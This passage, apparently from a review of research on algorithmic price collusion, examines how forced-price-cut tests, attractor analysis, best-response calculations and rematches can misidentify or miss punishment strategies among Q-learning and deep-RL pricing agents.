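A single forced price cut reveals only a small part of each seller's pricing rule. Two sellers can therefore show a price drop, a loss for the seller that deviated and a return to the earlier price, even though one of them could profit from a different cut. A test can also miss punishment if the forced cut is too short or the scoring rule too narrow.

### A pair in which only one seller punishes

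Den Boer and colleagues constructed a small example of a false positive, using a pair of rules called CCDC and CDCC. Seller A follows CCDC and seller B follows CDCC. When the experimenter forces A to cut its price, prices follow the same path as between two win-stay-lose-shift sellers, and A loses more from the cut than it gains.

The paths match because the win-stay-lose-shift rule, CDDC, shares its third letter with A's rule, its second with B's and its fourth with both. A's second letter determines what A does when B undercuts it. The forced cut never leads to that situation, so the test cannot show that A's rule differs from win-stay-lose-shift there.

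Den Boer and colleagues do not force B to cut its price. If they did, A would keep its price high and B would profit from the cut. B could gain much more by pricing low permanently, because A prices high whenever its own previous price was high. B would then earn 0.3679 per period instead of 0.3375, or 9 percent more, while A would earn only 0.1180.

A is deterred from cutting its price because B would punish it, and no other rule would earn A more against B at a discount factor of 0.95. B has no such reason to keep its own price high, so the pair is not in equilibrium.

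Reversing the roles exposes every pair of this kind in the two-price market, according to a count by hand that goes beyond the published example. Of the 64 pairs of rules that stay at the high price, ten show the drop, the return and the loss when the first seller deviates (again at a discount factor of 0.95). In seven of these, the first seller would ignore a cut by the second. The other three, which pass in both directions, are one pair of win-stay-lose-shift sellers and the two ways of pairing win-stay-lose-shift with CDCC. Starting from the high price, neither seller in these three pairs could earn more by switching to any other rule.

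With fifteen prices, testing both sellers gives no such guarantee. Each seller's rule has 225 entries, and a pair that returns to its old prices after five periods has used only about five of them.

Den Boer and colleagues conclude that the price pattern cannot prove that there is a collusive equilibrium, even in an individual run. Their conclusion does not rule out such equilibria. In the published version of their paper, they accept that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, though only on timescales too long to matter to a firm.

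Another false positive comes from a rule that Q-learners sometimes learn. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared Q-learners with people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some of the Q-learners cooperated only after a round in which both players had defected, a rule the researchers call win-shift-lose-shift. Two agents following this rule alternate between cooperating together and defecting together.

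Suppose two sellers follow this rule and the experimenter forces one to price low in a period when both would have priced high. Both price low in the next period and high in the one after, as they would have done without the deviation. The impulse response is therefore zero, and the deviator keeps its extra profit. Only an experimenter who skips the baseline run would mistake these prices for punishment followed by forgiveness.

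### Sellers that punish price rises

Epivent and Lambin (2024) reported in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* that aggressive price wars follow price rises as well as price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso later found that most of their agents also cut their prices after a rival raised its price.

Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 that punishing a price rise is still part of genuine collusion. Grim trigger, for example, ends cooperation after any departure from the agreed price, upward or downward. They still found the behaviour puzzling. An economist may write a strategy that treats all departures alike, but these agents learn by trial and error, without a theory that would lead them to do so.

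The reply is correct as a matter of definition, and Epivent and Lambin themselves accept that an equilibrium can include this behaviour. An agent loses no profit by threatening to punish price rises if nobody wants to raise prices. But it is unclear why agents would learn to punish them.

One possible reason is that a low price is a good response to another low price. After most forced cuts in the 2020 market, the deviator's next price is about 1.56. Under the demand formula, a responder that charges 1.54 in that period earns about 0.259, whereas one that stays at 1.78 earns about 0.204. If each seller has learned that the other prices low after any disturbance, it has an immediate reason to price low too. Such sellers would punish price cuts without having learned anything specific about cuts.

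Epivent and Lambin also found that the algorithms may settle on outcomes worse than the one-shot Nash outcome and penalise departures from them. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the agents chose from a range of prices shifted below the Nash price and punished moves up towards it. This can also happen in equilibrium, since a sufficiently severe punishment can hold players to an outcome they all dislike. But it is hard to argue that these agents learned to punish because punishment raised their profits. Their responses seem to stabilise whatever price they have settled on, high or low.

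A rival's reaction to a price cut may still deter the cut even if the rival would also have reacted to a price rise, because the seller making the cut loses just as much either way. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso base more of their argument on how prices return.

### Returning from every starting point

When policies are frozen, play eventually settles into a single price pair or a repeating cycle, called an attractor. The starting pairs that lead to an attractor form its basin.

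Lopes de Moraes and De Losso audited their 1,024 trained pairs by following each pair's rules from all 225 starting points. In 914 pairs, or 89 percent, every starting point led to the same attractor. Prices in such a pair return after any disturbance, so their return after a price cut cannot show that the sellers recognised the cut, punished it and then forgave it.

The 2020 experiment had already found the same thing. Calvano and colleagues drew the rules of each run as a graph, with an arrow from every pair of prices to the next. In 92 percent of runs, every pair eventually led to the long-run prices, and in 98 percent, at most two pairs did not. In the run they describe in detail, the paths moved first towards low, similar prices and then climbed to the long-run prices through a few pairs. Calvano and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents systematically restart cooperation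 after a punishment, whereas Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take almost the same figure as evidence against a punishment mechanism.

The two-price market shows why the figure cannot settle the question either way:

| Rules of the two sellers | Starting points that lead to both pricing high | Does the responder punish a cut? |
|---|---|---|
| Always high (CCCC), both | 4 of 4 | No |
| CCDC and CDCC | 4 of 4 | Only one of the two does |
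| Win-stay-lose-shift (CDDC), both | 4 of 4 | Yes |
| Grim trigger (CDDD), both | 1 of 4 | Yes |

Win-stay-lose-shift sellers return to the same prices from any starting point, and their punishment makes a price cut unprofitable. Unconditional sellers also return from any starting point, but they don't punish. With a single attractor, the return therefore doesn't show whether sellers punish. The experimenter has to look at what happens between the cut and the return.

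### What random rules would do

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers and ran the same test on them to see how much of the pattern could arise without learning. They ran five trials on each pair, whether trained or random.

| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attractors per pair, on average | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of starting points in the largest basin | 99.3% | 77.5% |
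| Trials in which prices returned exactly | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Periods until they returned, on average | 5.1 | 14.1 |

Random rules return so often because there are only 225 pairs of prices, so paths from different starting points soon meet and then stay together. Detecting a return therefore multiplies the odds that a rule was trained rather than random by only about 1.4 (99.2 divided by 70.4). The speed of the return distinguishes the two much better.

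A drop in the responder's price is also weaker evidence of punishment than it looks. The most common settled price in the 2020 experiment, 1.78, has nine of the fifteen available prices below it, so a responder that picked its next price at random would go lower 60 percent of the time. In the audit, the responder went lower in 99 percent of trained pairs.

An unprofitable cut doesn't rule out random rules either. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that two sellers pricing at random in this market earn about 0.28 each per period, compared with 0.322 each when both charge 1.78. If a random pair happened to settle at 1.78 and a forced cut then set both sellers pricing at random for fourteen periods, the deviator would lose about 0.4 on average at a discount factor of 0.95. That is more than ten times its gain from the cut. Experimenters usually test pairs that have settled at profitable prices,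 so almost any disturbance will lower profits for a while.

These figures imply that perhaps two in five random pairs that settled at 1.78 would show both a drop and a return, and the cut would usually be unprofitable for them as well. A pass by a single pair is therefore weak evidence of a reward-and-punishment strategy. But about nine in ten of the trained pairs pass, far more than random rules can explain. Training has systematically filled the off-path parts of the tables with low prices, for reasons still to be explained.

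### Prices that fall further than the forced cut

After a forced cut from 1.78 to 1.74, both prices fall further, to about 1.55. Calvano and colleagues cite this overshooting as evidence that the prices are not just returning mechanically to a resting point.

The overshooting is a good argument against smooth adjustment, in which a small push causes a small displacement that then shrinks, but a weaker one against the attractor explanation. A learned rule is a table with a separate entry for every pair of prices, and neighbouring entries need not be similar. Even with random tables, both sellers' next prices would be below 1.74 in about 28 percent of cases. The overshooting is too consistent for the low prices to be due to chance, but sellers that had learned to price low after every disturbance would also overshoot.

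Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the off-path behaviour to a "visitation funnel". As exploration fades, the agents spend nearly all their time near the prices they have settled on. Estimates for other situations keep their starting values or rest on a few samples, so the resulting rules look arbitrary outside a small region. *Less than meets the eye* gives a similar explanation.

The exploration schedule of the 2020 experiment suggests that this is only partly right. Suppose a pair of agents has reached its eventual prices by the time each agent is choosing randomly in 2 percent of periods. Before a typical run ends, each agent will still try each price about 290 times by chance. The other agent will nearly always answer with its usual response, so both will often experience what follows a one-period cut. But the responder will try any particular alternative to that response only about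 0.2 times on average, because this requires two random choices in a row, first the cut and then the alternative response.

If the responder had kept its price at 1.78, those roughly 290 trials would have raised the deviator's estimate of a profitable cut's value until it adopted the cut. So the responder's reaction probably helps keep the price high, at least against one-period cuts. But the responder has little recent evidence on whether it would do better to ignore a cut, so its threat may not be credible. Neither agent has had much chance to discover a profitable deviation that takes several steps.

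The audit also made the price grid finer without adding training, so the agents had less experience of each situation. The average price was 64 percent of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price with 15 prices, 33 percent with 50, and 23 percent with 200. This result fits both explanations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso had used the funnel to predict a fall, but a fall is also expected if punishment keeps prices high, because punishment should weaken when agents have less experience of what follows a price cut.

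### Rules written by hand

Agents with a one-period memory can punish in a recognisable way. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed this by writing two punishing rules into tables the same size as those agents use. The first rule charges the Nash price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold, and otherwise cooperates. The second has the same trigger, but also charges the Nash price if its own last price was the Nash price. They then had a scripted rival undercut for five periods and return to the cooperative price. The first rule punished for exactly five periods, and the second punished permanently.

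The tables have room for a clear punishment rule. On a map, the handwritten rules form clean bands of high and low prices, while the learned rules look like scattered dots. Memory size is therefore not what makes the learned rules so irregular. Irregular rules might still deter deviation, because the deviator's profit depends only on the few table entries that play passes through after the price cut.

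The audit also compared each agent's reactions to its rival's price with those of a seller that maximises current profit. The rank correlation averaged only 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84 across agents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the off-path rules have no best-response structure that could support a threat. But we would also expect a low correlation from a fixed punishment. A seller using grim trigger charges the same low price whether its rival cuts its price a little, cuts it a lot or raises it, whereas a seller that maximises current profit raises its price when its rival does.

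The attractor evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the audit's claim that it finds no punishment mechanism. The drop and return do not show that the agents distinguish price cuts from other disturbances, or that forgiveness explains the return. The response still makes the standard cut unprofitable in most pairs, which is what deterring that cut requires. The audit's evidence from optimal deviations, scripted opponents and unfamiliar partners more seriously challenges any broader claim.

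### Punishment that never ends

The opposite error arises with grim trigger, which can deter price cuts but fails any test that requires prices to return. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price simulations, only 2.4 percent of runs ended with both sellers using grim trigger. Kasberger and colleagues likewise found that Q-learners hardly ever learned it when they trained with one fixed partner, but it became prevalent when they switched partners within larger groups. Requiring prices to return would therefore exclude few punishers among agents trained in fixed pairs, but could exclude many among agents trained in groups.

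### Punishment that waits for a second cut

Some rules do not punish a single defection. Kasberger and colleagues consider, for example, tit-for-two-tats, under which a player cooperates unless the other player defected in both of the last two rounds. This rule requires a two-period memory.

Suppose two sellers in the two-price market follow this rule and the discount factor is 0.95. After a one-period forced cut, the deviator gains 0.0304 and the responder keeps the high price, so the standard test would detect no punishment. If the experimenter forces the cut for two periods, the responder prices low in the third, when the deviator returns to the high price and earns only 0.1180. Both sellers then price high again. After discounting, the deviator gains 0.059 from the two cuts and loses 0.198 from the response, a net loss of about 0.139.

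The one-period test correctly shows that a single price cut is profitable. A seller could cut its price every second period without triggering the punishment, so two sellers playing tit-for-two-tats are not in equilibrium. But it would be wrong to conclude that the responder never punishes, or that a lasting price cut would be profitable.

In one variant of the 2020 experiment, agents remembered two periods and barely reacted to one-period price cuts. They probably had too little training to learn to punish, but some may have learned to punish only after a second cut. Forcing two cuts in a row would distinguish these explanations. Agents with a one-period memory cannot count cuts, but they can ignore small ones. The audit's handwritten rules, for instance, would ignore any cut that left the price above their threshold.

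A responder may also punish too mildly to deter. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports that about 20 percent of the runs in which the forced cut was profitable still showed punishment and recovery, and that further learning did not make the punishment stronger. These runs should count as failures of deterrence, but an experimenter who records only whether the cut was profitable would miss that the agents do react to each other.

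### Agents that punish themselves

In all these cases, the punishment comes from the responder. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, trained Q-learners that could see only their own last price, so they could not react to their rivals. Harrington had suggested that, in a simple market like this one, a rule against collusion could prohibit algorithms from conditioning their prices on a rival's past prices, and Courthoud wanted to know whether that ban would be enough.

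Courthoud used a more competitive version of the 2020 market, with five prices, and trained 100 pairs of sellers. Their prices and profits ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the Nash level. Courthoud then forced one seller to charge its static best response for a single period. The rival had to keep its price during that period. Once the deviator was free to choose again, it cut its price further, earned less than before for a few periods and then returned to the high price.

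The deviating agent's own rule makes a price cut look unprofitable. Late in training, an agent that randomly tries a lower price almost always returns to its usual rule in the next period, and that rule prescribes a still lower price. The agent therefore associates the first cut with the poor profits that follow. To discover that it could cut once and then hold that price, it would have to make another random choice in the next period, which becomes very rare as exploration fades.

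The test's result for these agents depends on what the experimenter measures. The deviator's profit falls after a price cut, which suggests punishment, but the responder's impulse response is zero, which suggests none. Comparing three runs resolves the conflict. Holding the responder to its baseline prices changes nothing, so the loss from its reaction, H, is zero. If the deviator loses overall, G is negative, so the deviator's own later prices made the cut unprofitable.

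Courthoud argues that this behaviour fits Harrington's definition of collusion. This is hard to reconcile with the idea behind the definition, that a firm keeps its price high because of how its rivals would respond to a cut. Here the rival would not respond, and a seller that cut its price and kept it low would profit. Courthoud found that an agent retrained against its frozen rival learned to earn more. The high prices are spurious in this sense, although a simple comparison of the deviator's profits would make them look genuine.

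Self-punishment would probably be much weaker in the standard 2020 market. If the rival stays at 1.78, a seller that drops to the lowest price on the grid earns only about 0.005 less per period than it would at 1.78, because the extra sales nearly make up for the lower price. It would have to stay there about eight periods to cancel the gain from the standard forced cut. The quick losses in that experiment must therefore come mainly from the responder's price cut. In more competitive markets, the experimenter needs the held run to find out which seller's behaviour causes the loss.

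## Stronger checks: the best possible deviation and an unfamiliar partner

After a forced price cut, the deviator goes back to the rule it learned in training. But a seller looking for extra profit could instead keep cutting, wait out a punishment, or lead its rival to a different pair of prices. An experimenter can cover all of these options by computing the most profitable plan against the rival's fixed rule. In a separate check, the experimenter can pair an agent with a partner it did not train with, to see whether its behaviour depends on its training partner.

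### Solving for the best plan

Against a frozen partner, the same price charged in the same situation always has the same result. The repeated game therefore becomes a decision problem for a single agent. Let f(s) be the partner's price in situation s. If the agent charges p, it earns π(p, f(s)), and the next situation is the pair of prices (p, f(s)). The most the agent can earn from s onwards, V(s), satisfies

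V(s) = max over p of [π(p, f(s)) + δV(p, f(s))]

Dynamic programming solves this by repetition. The experimenter starts with a guess of zero for every situation, works out the expression in brackets for each price in each situation, and keeps the largest result as the new guess for that situation. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most δ. In the 2020 market, a round takes 3,375 small calculations, and a few hundred rounds give a very accurate answer. The best-response gain is V at the settled prices minus what the agent earns by following its own rule.

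In the two-price market with a win-stay-lose-shift partner and a discount factor of 0.95, always pricing high is worth 6.750. If the agent alone has just priced low, the partner will price low next. The agent's best reply is to price low for that period and then return to the high price, which is worth 6.635. A cut is therefore worth 0.3679 + 0.95 × 6.635 = 6.671, which is less than 6.750. Since 6.635 already assumes the best possible continuation, no plan that begins with a cut can do better than always pricing high.

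With more prices, a single cut can fail while a longer plan succeeds. Suppose two sellers in the 2020 market have settled at 1.78, and a cut by one of them lowers its profit from 0.322 to about 0.25 for four periods. If prices then return to 1.78, the cut has lost money. But suppose the responder, following its table, also keeps charging 1.82 once it has charged 1.82 and its rival 1.66. A deviator that can steer play to that pair of prices earns about 0.368 in every later period. Its discounted profit rises by nearly 8 percent, including the four bad periods.

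### How often agents play a best response

Den Boer and colleagues solved this problem for every rule in the two-price market and compared the answers with the rules that agents had learned in 1,000 training runs. About 41 percent of the runs ended with both sellers using win-stay-lose-shift, 3.6 percent with both using always-defect and 2.4 percent with both using grim trigger. The remaining 53 percent or so ended at no equilibrium. In another set of runs, making exploration fade a hundred times more slowly raised the share at the two high-price equilibria only from 46 to 55 percent.

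Their strict standard requires a best response in every situation, including those that settled play never reaches. A weaker standard requires only that neither seller could gain by changing its rule, starting from the prices they have settled on. At a discount factor of 0.95, a seller in this market meets the weaker standard whenever its partner answers a cut with a low price. Four of the eight rules that keep to a shared high price answer a cut this way, so 16 of the 64 possible pairs meet the weaker standard. Only two of those 16, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift each paired with itself, also meet the strict one. Some of the 53 percent may therefore be pairs in which neither seller could have gained by changing its rule.

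Even with fifteen prices, finding the best plan against one partner is easy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this for all 2,048 agents in their 1,024 pairs. Although the standard one-period cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of the pairs, the best plan would have raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average and by 93.7 percent at most. Only 124 agents were already playing a best response, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

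A seller probably can't gain 17.5 percent by undercutting alone. If two sellers have settled at a price of 1.78 and one never reacts, the other can gain only about 10 percent by charging its static best response forever. So in many pairs, the best plan probably also leads the partner to charge more than before.

These figures assume that the partner stays frozen. A partner that kept learning would eventually abandon a price that was no longer profitable, but Q-learning can take a long time to do so. With a learning rate of 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.95, if the same situation recurs every period, each update closes only 0.75 percent of the gap between the old estimate and the new value. Half the gap remains after about 90 periods, when less than 1 percent of the total discounted profit is left to earn. The partner might switch much sooner if another price had almost the same estimate.

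A best response can also leave the partner well off. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, trained 1,000 Q-learning policies in a market like the 2020 one and calculated the best response to each. Some policies did well both with their training partner and against a best-responding opponent, so even an optimal opponent kept prices high. Bandit policies that had colluded with their training partners were often easy to exploit. The partner's earnings under the best plan are therefore worth recording along with the agent's gain.

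### Why the 2020 figures look so different

The 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues seems to contradict the audit. They report that both agents were playing a best response on path in 50.5 percent of runs. The share was about two-thirds in runs with constant prices, 29 percent with two-period cycles and 2.5 percent with longer cycles. The payoff an agent gives up by not playing a best response, which they call its Q-loss, averaged 0.2 percent on path and 1.8 percent across all situations. They conclude that trained agents leave very little room for exploitation, "no matter how smart the opponent is".

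Differences in training explain at most part of the gap. The main population in the audit trained for a fixed two million steps, with play restarting every 10,000 steps. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also trained five pairs without restarts and stopped them by the original convergence rule. The one-period cut failed in all five, and the average best-response gain was 10.4 percent. Five pairs is a small sample, but that gain is about fifty times the Q-loss reported in 2020.

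Their explanation is that the two measures allow different deviations. As they read the 2020 procedure, the Q-loss is what an agent could gain by changing one price and then returning to its learned rule. The best-response gain allows any number of further changes. An agent might therefore have no profitable single change on path but still have a profitable plan that leaves the path.

The 2020 paper's wording fits either reading. Calvano and colleagues write that fixing the rival's rule produces a system of linear equations for the true Q-values. The equations are linear only if the agent's own later prices are fixed too, because choosing the best later price puts a maximum into each equation. The word "linear" therefore supports the audit's reading. But the equation they start from contains this maximum, and they describe the solutions as best responses to the rival's strategy. They may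 have used "linear" loosely, since one standard way to solve the full problem is to solve a series of linear systems.

The numbers fit the audit's reading better. The gain from any plan equals the discounted sum of the gains from its steps, where each step's gain assumes that the agent then returns to its old rule. At a discount factor of 0.95, the weights in this sum add up to 20, so a total gain of 17.5 percent requires an average gain of about 0.9 percent per step, and a total of 10.4 percent requires about 0.5 percent. If the Q-loss measures single steps, the 2020 average of 1.8 percent across all situations is more than enough to allow such plans. If it measures the full gain, agents trained under the same stopping rule would have given up 0.2 percent in one study but 10.4 percent in the other.

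The 2020 results for forced cuts support the same conclusion, though more weakly. Among runs that settled at 1.78, about 2 percent of forced cuts were profitable. Two sellers at that price have 18 possible cuts between them, so if the chances were independent, about two-thirds of pairs would have no profitable cut. That is close to the 69 percent of runs with a shared constant price that Calvano and colleagues count as equilibria. The chances are surely not independent, and the calculation leaves out price rises, so the match could be a coincidence.

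If the audit's reading is correct, the 2020 equilibrium share adds little to the evidence from the forced cuts, and it doesn't support the claim about smart opponents. Calvano and colleagues deposited replication data, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso published their trained tables. Calculating both measures for the same agents would settle the question.

### Retraining one agent

Dynamic programming requires a full copy of the partner's rule and a manageable number of situations. When an exact solution isn't feasible, the experimenter can use a learning algorithm to search for a profitable plan. Courthoud took trained pairs, froze one agent's table, and retrained the other with exploration reset to its starting level. The retrained agent ended up earning more, both when the agents could see only their own last price and when they could see both prices. As a control, Courthoud retrained an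 agent against a seller that always charged the one-shot Nash price, and that agent found nothing better than competitive pricing.

The extra profit from retraining is a lower bound on the best-response gain, because the learner may miss a better plan. A clear gain proves that the partner's rule fails to deter some deviation. If retraining finds no gain, the search may have missed one. Running the same search against a partner with a known weakness, such as a seller that always prices high, would show whether the search can find a gain when one exists.

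Courthoud treats a gain as a sign of collusion, because nobody can exploit a competitive seller in this way. In the 2026 audit, the same kind of gain counts as a sign that deterrence is missing. Courthoud's interpretation would miss a perfectly enforced cartel. Retraining against a win-stay-lose-shift seller in the two-price market, for example, would find no gain, just as it finds none against a competitive seller. Retraining against a seller that always charges a high price would find a large gain, although that seller never punishes anybody. The test can reveal high prices that a cleverer rival could undermine, but it can't distinguish a weak punisher from a seller that doesn't punish.

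Retraining is also hard to do in a working market, because every other seller would have to keep its rule fixed in the meantime. Courthoud therefore tried a version that uses only one agent's records. It calculates the best policy from the most recent profit and the situation that followed for each combination of situation and price. Where agents could see both prices, the new policy charged clearly lower prices but did not earn significantly more, probably because it relied too heavily on single observations. In this version, a change of policy is therefore weaker evidence than a profit gain in actual play.

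### Partners who have never met

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues rematched agents from different runs, mainly to find out whether firms could train their software in advance. They switched exploration off and left learning on. The profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent at first, as the agents kept trying prices that had worked with their old partners. It then recovered, and the new pairs settled at a somewhat lower profit gain than before, in less than a tenth of the original training time.

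With learning off, prices do not recover after a rematch. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe an earlier experiment in which Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn rematched frozen agents in a version of the market with twenty prices. The agents' training differed only in its random draws, yet the new pairs priced at the one-shot Nash level on average. Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that each policy had adapted too closely to one opponent. When agents could see only their own last price, however, prices stayed high after the rematch. Such agents cannot punish a rival, so high prices after a rematch are not evidence of punishment.

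The 2026 audit repeated the frozen rematch on the fifteen-price market, using an index that is 0 at the one-shot Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. It also played each agent against nine scripted opponents:

| Partner of the frozen agent | Average price index |
|---|---|
| The agent it trained with | 0.669 |
| An agent from another run | 0.134 |
| An agent from another run that had settled at the same price | 0.138 |
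| Nine scripted opponents, on average | 0.155 |
| Scripted: always the one-shot Nash price | 0.12 |
| Scripted: always the monopoly price | 0.22 |

The third row is the most surprising. If two agents each settled at 1.78 with a partner that also charged 1.78, then under their tables both would charge 1.78 again after that pair of prices, so two strangers who started there would stay there. The index is so low because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso averaged over all 225 starting pairs, and from most of the others the strangers do not reach the shared price. The rematch therefore mainly measures whether two agents can reach a common high price from other starting prices, not how each would respond to a cut from that price.

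Agents that continue to learn can rebuild high prices fairly quickly. Luo and colleagues paired independently trained Q-learners for 10,000 rounds, about three months if sellers update prices every 15 minutes. They treated the choice of starting policy and learning rate as a game and looked for its equilibria. With equal costs, the agents' profits were about 70 percent of the way from competitive to monopoly levels in one equilibrium and about 50 percent in another. With unequal costs, the lower-cost producer did better with a competitive policy, and collusion did not last.

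It is unclear whether the rebuilt prices depend on punishment. A rematched agent starts with estimates it learned in a profitable partnership. These are too high for the new partnership, so they act like optimistic starting values, which can produce high prices without punishment. Consistent with this, Luo and colleagues found less collusion when they scaled the inherited estimates down. They also found no evidence of credible threats among their trained pairs. Repeating the forced price cut after the new pairs settle would show whether they have learned to punish.

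### Scripted opponents and people

An agent's mistakes are easier to see against a scripted opponent, because the opponent's rule is known. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched their agents with a grim-trigger player. They started both sides at the cooperative price, because from a random pair of prices grim trigger would treat the first low price as a defection and never cooperate. Even from that start, 1,577 of the 2,048 agents (77 percent) undercut the opponent within four periods, and cooperation never resumed.

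They conclude that the agents have no working model of their opponent. The agents certainly fail to recognise a good offer. But settled prices differ from pair to pair, so a single cooperative price would be unfamiliar to most agents, and these agents tend to answer any unfamiliar pair of prices with a low price. An agent that punishes every departure from its own agreed price would also undercut an opponent that offers a different one. Setting the opponent's cooperative price to each agent's own settled price would remove this problem. An agent whose partner had charged that same price would then keep charging it, so the informative part of the test would be its response to a forced price cut by the scripted opponent.

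In a simpler market, a learned punishment rule did work with unfamiliar partners. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) used identical goods, whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and sixty simulated buyers who would each pay up to 4. The seller with the lowest price served all the buyers, and sellers tied at that price split them. Two Q-learners reached an average price of 3.97. Werner then chose one trained algorithm to play against people. Each candidate's score was its average profit across all situations multiplied by the share of situations in which it played a best response. The chosen algorithm followed a form of win-stay-lose-shift, in which it charged 4 if everyone had just charged 4 or everyone had just charged 1, and otherwise charged 1.

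Participants knew they faced an algorithm, but they had to work out its rule from experience. The average price was 2.61 when one person played the algorithm and 2.48 when two people played each other, a difference that was not statistically significant. Werner estimates that by the last of three repeated games, 61 percent of participants always cooperated, 10 percent always defected, and 29 percent tried to exploit the algorithm by undercutting it each time it returned to a price of 4.

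In a two-seller market, this last plan earns less than cooperation. The exploiter alternates between 180 and 30 per period, for an average of 105, while cooperation earns 120. With one person and two such algorithms, exploitation averages 100 and cooperation earns 80, so the same rule no longer deters exploitation. About 29 percent of participants exploited the algorithms in that market too, and 48 percent cooperated, a lower share than in the two-seller market.

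The algorithm was far from typical, because Werner selected it from ten million simulated markets for being hard to exploit. Only about 34 percent of all two-seller algorithms learned some form of win-stay-lose-shift, although all of the 100 best-scoring ones did. The conditions for learning were also much better than in the 2020 experiment. With six prices, an agent has 216 table cells to fill instead of 3,375, and exploration in the selected setting faded about 400 times more slowly. Agents with that much off-path experience are more likely to learn a rule that works with unfamiliar partners.

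### Whether a convention can punish

Agents that punish departures could still fail in a rematch, because a punishment strategy has to specify what counts as a departure, and two pairs of agents can settle that differently. A firm that has kept to one agreed price for years might well start a price war with a newcomer used to another. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso instead take the failed rematches as evidence against punishment, because they see deterrence as belonging to an individual agent and a convention as existing only within the pair.

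In the two-price market, for example, a grim-trigger seller and a win-stay-lose-shift seller keep their prices high if both start high, and at a discount factor of 0.95 neither can gain by cutting its price. From the other three starting points, the grim-trigger seller prices low forever while the other tries the high price every second period. An experimenter who averaged over all four starting points would see high prices collapse, although both sellers punish.

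Werner found something similar in trained agents. In markets with three sellers, about half of the 100 best-scoring algorithms had learned punishments lasting more than one period, and 81 percent of these strategies had a price path that appeared only once. When people played against algorithms of this type that they could not profitably exploit, prices were lower than when they played against the simpler win-stay-lose-shift rule. The punishments were effective but too complicated for a newcomer to work out.

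So a convention between two particular agents can be a punishment strategy, provided that the responses leave neither agent with a profitable deviation. Most of the audited pairs fail that condition because at least one agent could gain by switching to its best response, and they would fail it even if their high prices had survived every rematch. An experimenter could test whether agents respond to a stranger's price cut as they do to a training partner's by taking two agents that settled at the same price in different runs, starting them at that price, and forcing one of them to cut.

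## Deep reinforcement learning agents in markets and cooperation games

Most of the agents discussed so far kept a table with a separate entry for every pair of past prices. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which calculates the agent's next action, or the value of each action, from what the agent observes. Training the network on one situation also changes its output in others, so the agent may react to a price cut even if it has never experienced a similar one. Without a table, the experimenter can no longer read the agent's rule entry by entry.

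### Continuous prices

Kevin Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* uses the 2020 market but lets sellers charge any price within a range. The agents learn by soft actor-critic. Its critic networks estimate how profitable each price is. Its actor network turns the last pair of prices into the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, from which the agent draws its next price. The algorithm also rewards the agent for keeping some randomness, so it never stops exploring.

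Agents like these never settle on one exact price. For the test, Frick switched off learning, made each agent charge its mean price, and waited 50 periods for prices to settle. One agent then charged its static best response for a single period, and Frick compared its profits over 100 periods with those in a baseline run. Using the mean removes randomness, so one run with the deviation and one baseline run are enough. But the agents trained against partners whose prices varied at random, and an agent that punishes small price cuts might also react to those variations.

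Frick trained 100 pairs for 50,000 periods each. The profit gain averaged about 30 percent and ranged from 10 to 60 percent, compared with 85 percent for the Q-learners of 2020. Frick puts the gain from pricing uniformly at random at 40 percent, so many of these agents earned no more than random pricing would have. The forced cut was tested at several stages of training:

| Periods of training | Share of cuts that did not pay | Median gain | Mean gain |
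|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 41% | 0.0012% | 0.10% |
| 20,000 | 32% | 0.0042% | 0.11% |
| 30,000 | 29% | 0.0071% | 0.22% |
| 40,000 | 31% | 0.0059% | 0.085% |
| 50,000 | 36% | 0.0029% | 0.06% |

The share was highest after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the one-shot Nash level. A seller near the Nash price is already charging almost its best response, so the forced change gains it almost nothing, and even a tiny later loss makes the change unprofitable. The high share at that point is therefore not a sign of deterrence. Some of the 36 percent at the end may have the same explanation.

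The small gains from profitable price cuts do not show that punishment had nearly deterred them. Frick emphasises that these gains are typically only hundredths of a percent, but they are averages over 100 periods. Two sellers with a profit gain of 30 percent, for example, charge about 1.56. Under the demand formula, the best one-period cut from that price raises profit by about 1 percent in that period, or 0.01 percent averaged over 100 periods. A deviator whose rival never reacted would therefore also gain only about 0.01 percent.

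The weak punishments appeared in about 20 percent of the runs where the cut was profitable. Including these, some form of punishment seems to occur in about half of the runs. Frick also repeated the unprofitable cuts for five periods in a row, and 83 percent of them were still unprofitable.

Even within one pair, the response can depend on the size of the cut. In a run that Frick maps in detail, prices under the two rules can settle at either a high point or one close to the Nash price. After a small cut, prices climb back to the high point, but after a large one they fall to the low point and stay there.

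Frick also tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in the optimal-execution study described earlier. The PPO agents earned the highest profits in this market, reaching a profit gain above 80 percent in about 5,000 periods. They did so without punishment, charging high prices whatever their rivals did.

### When the action set makes agents follow each other

Most of the Q-learners tested by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cut their prices even after a rival raised its own. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, Banerjee (2023) reports that deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the same values as a Q-table but with a neural network, respond more as an economist would expect. These agents summarise up to eight periods of prices as one of 375 situations, then choose among six prices relative to the rival's current one: far below it,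 three steps below, one step below, equal to it, one step above, or three steps above.

Banerjee changed the rival's price for five periods and measured the responder's price at the end, averaging over 100 training runs:

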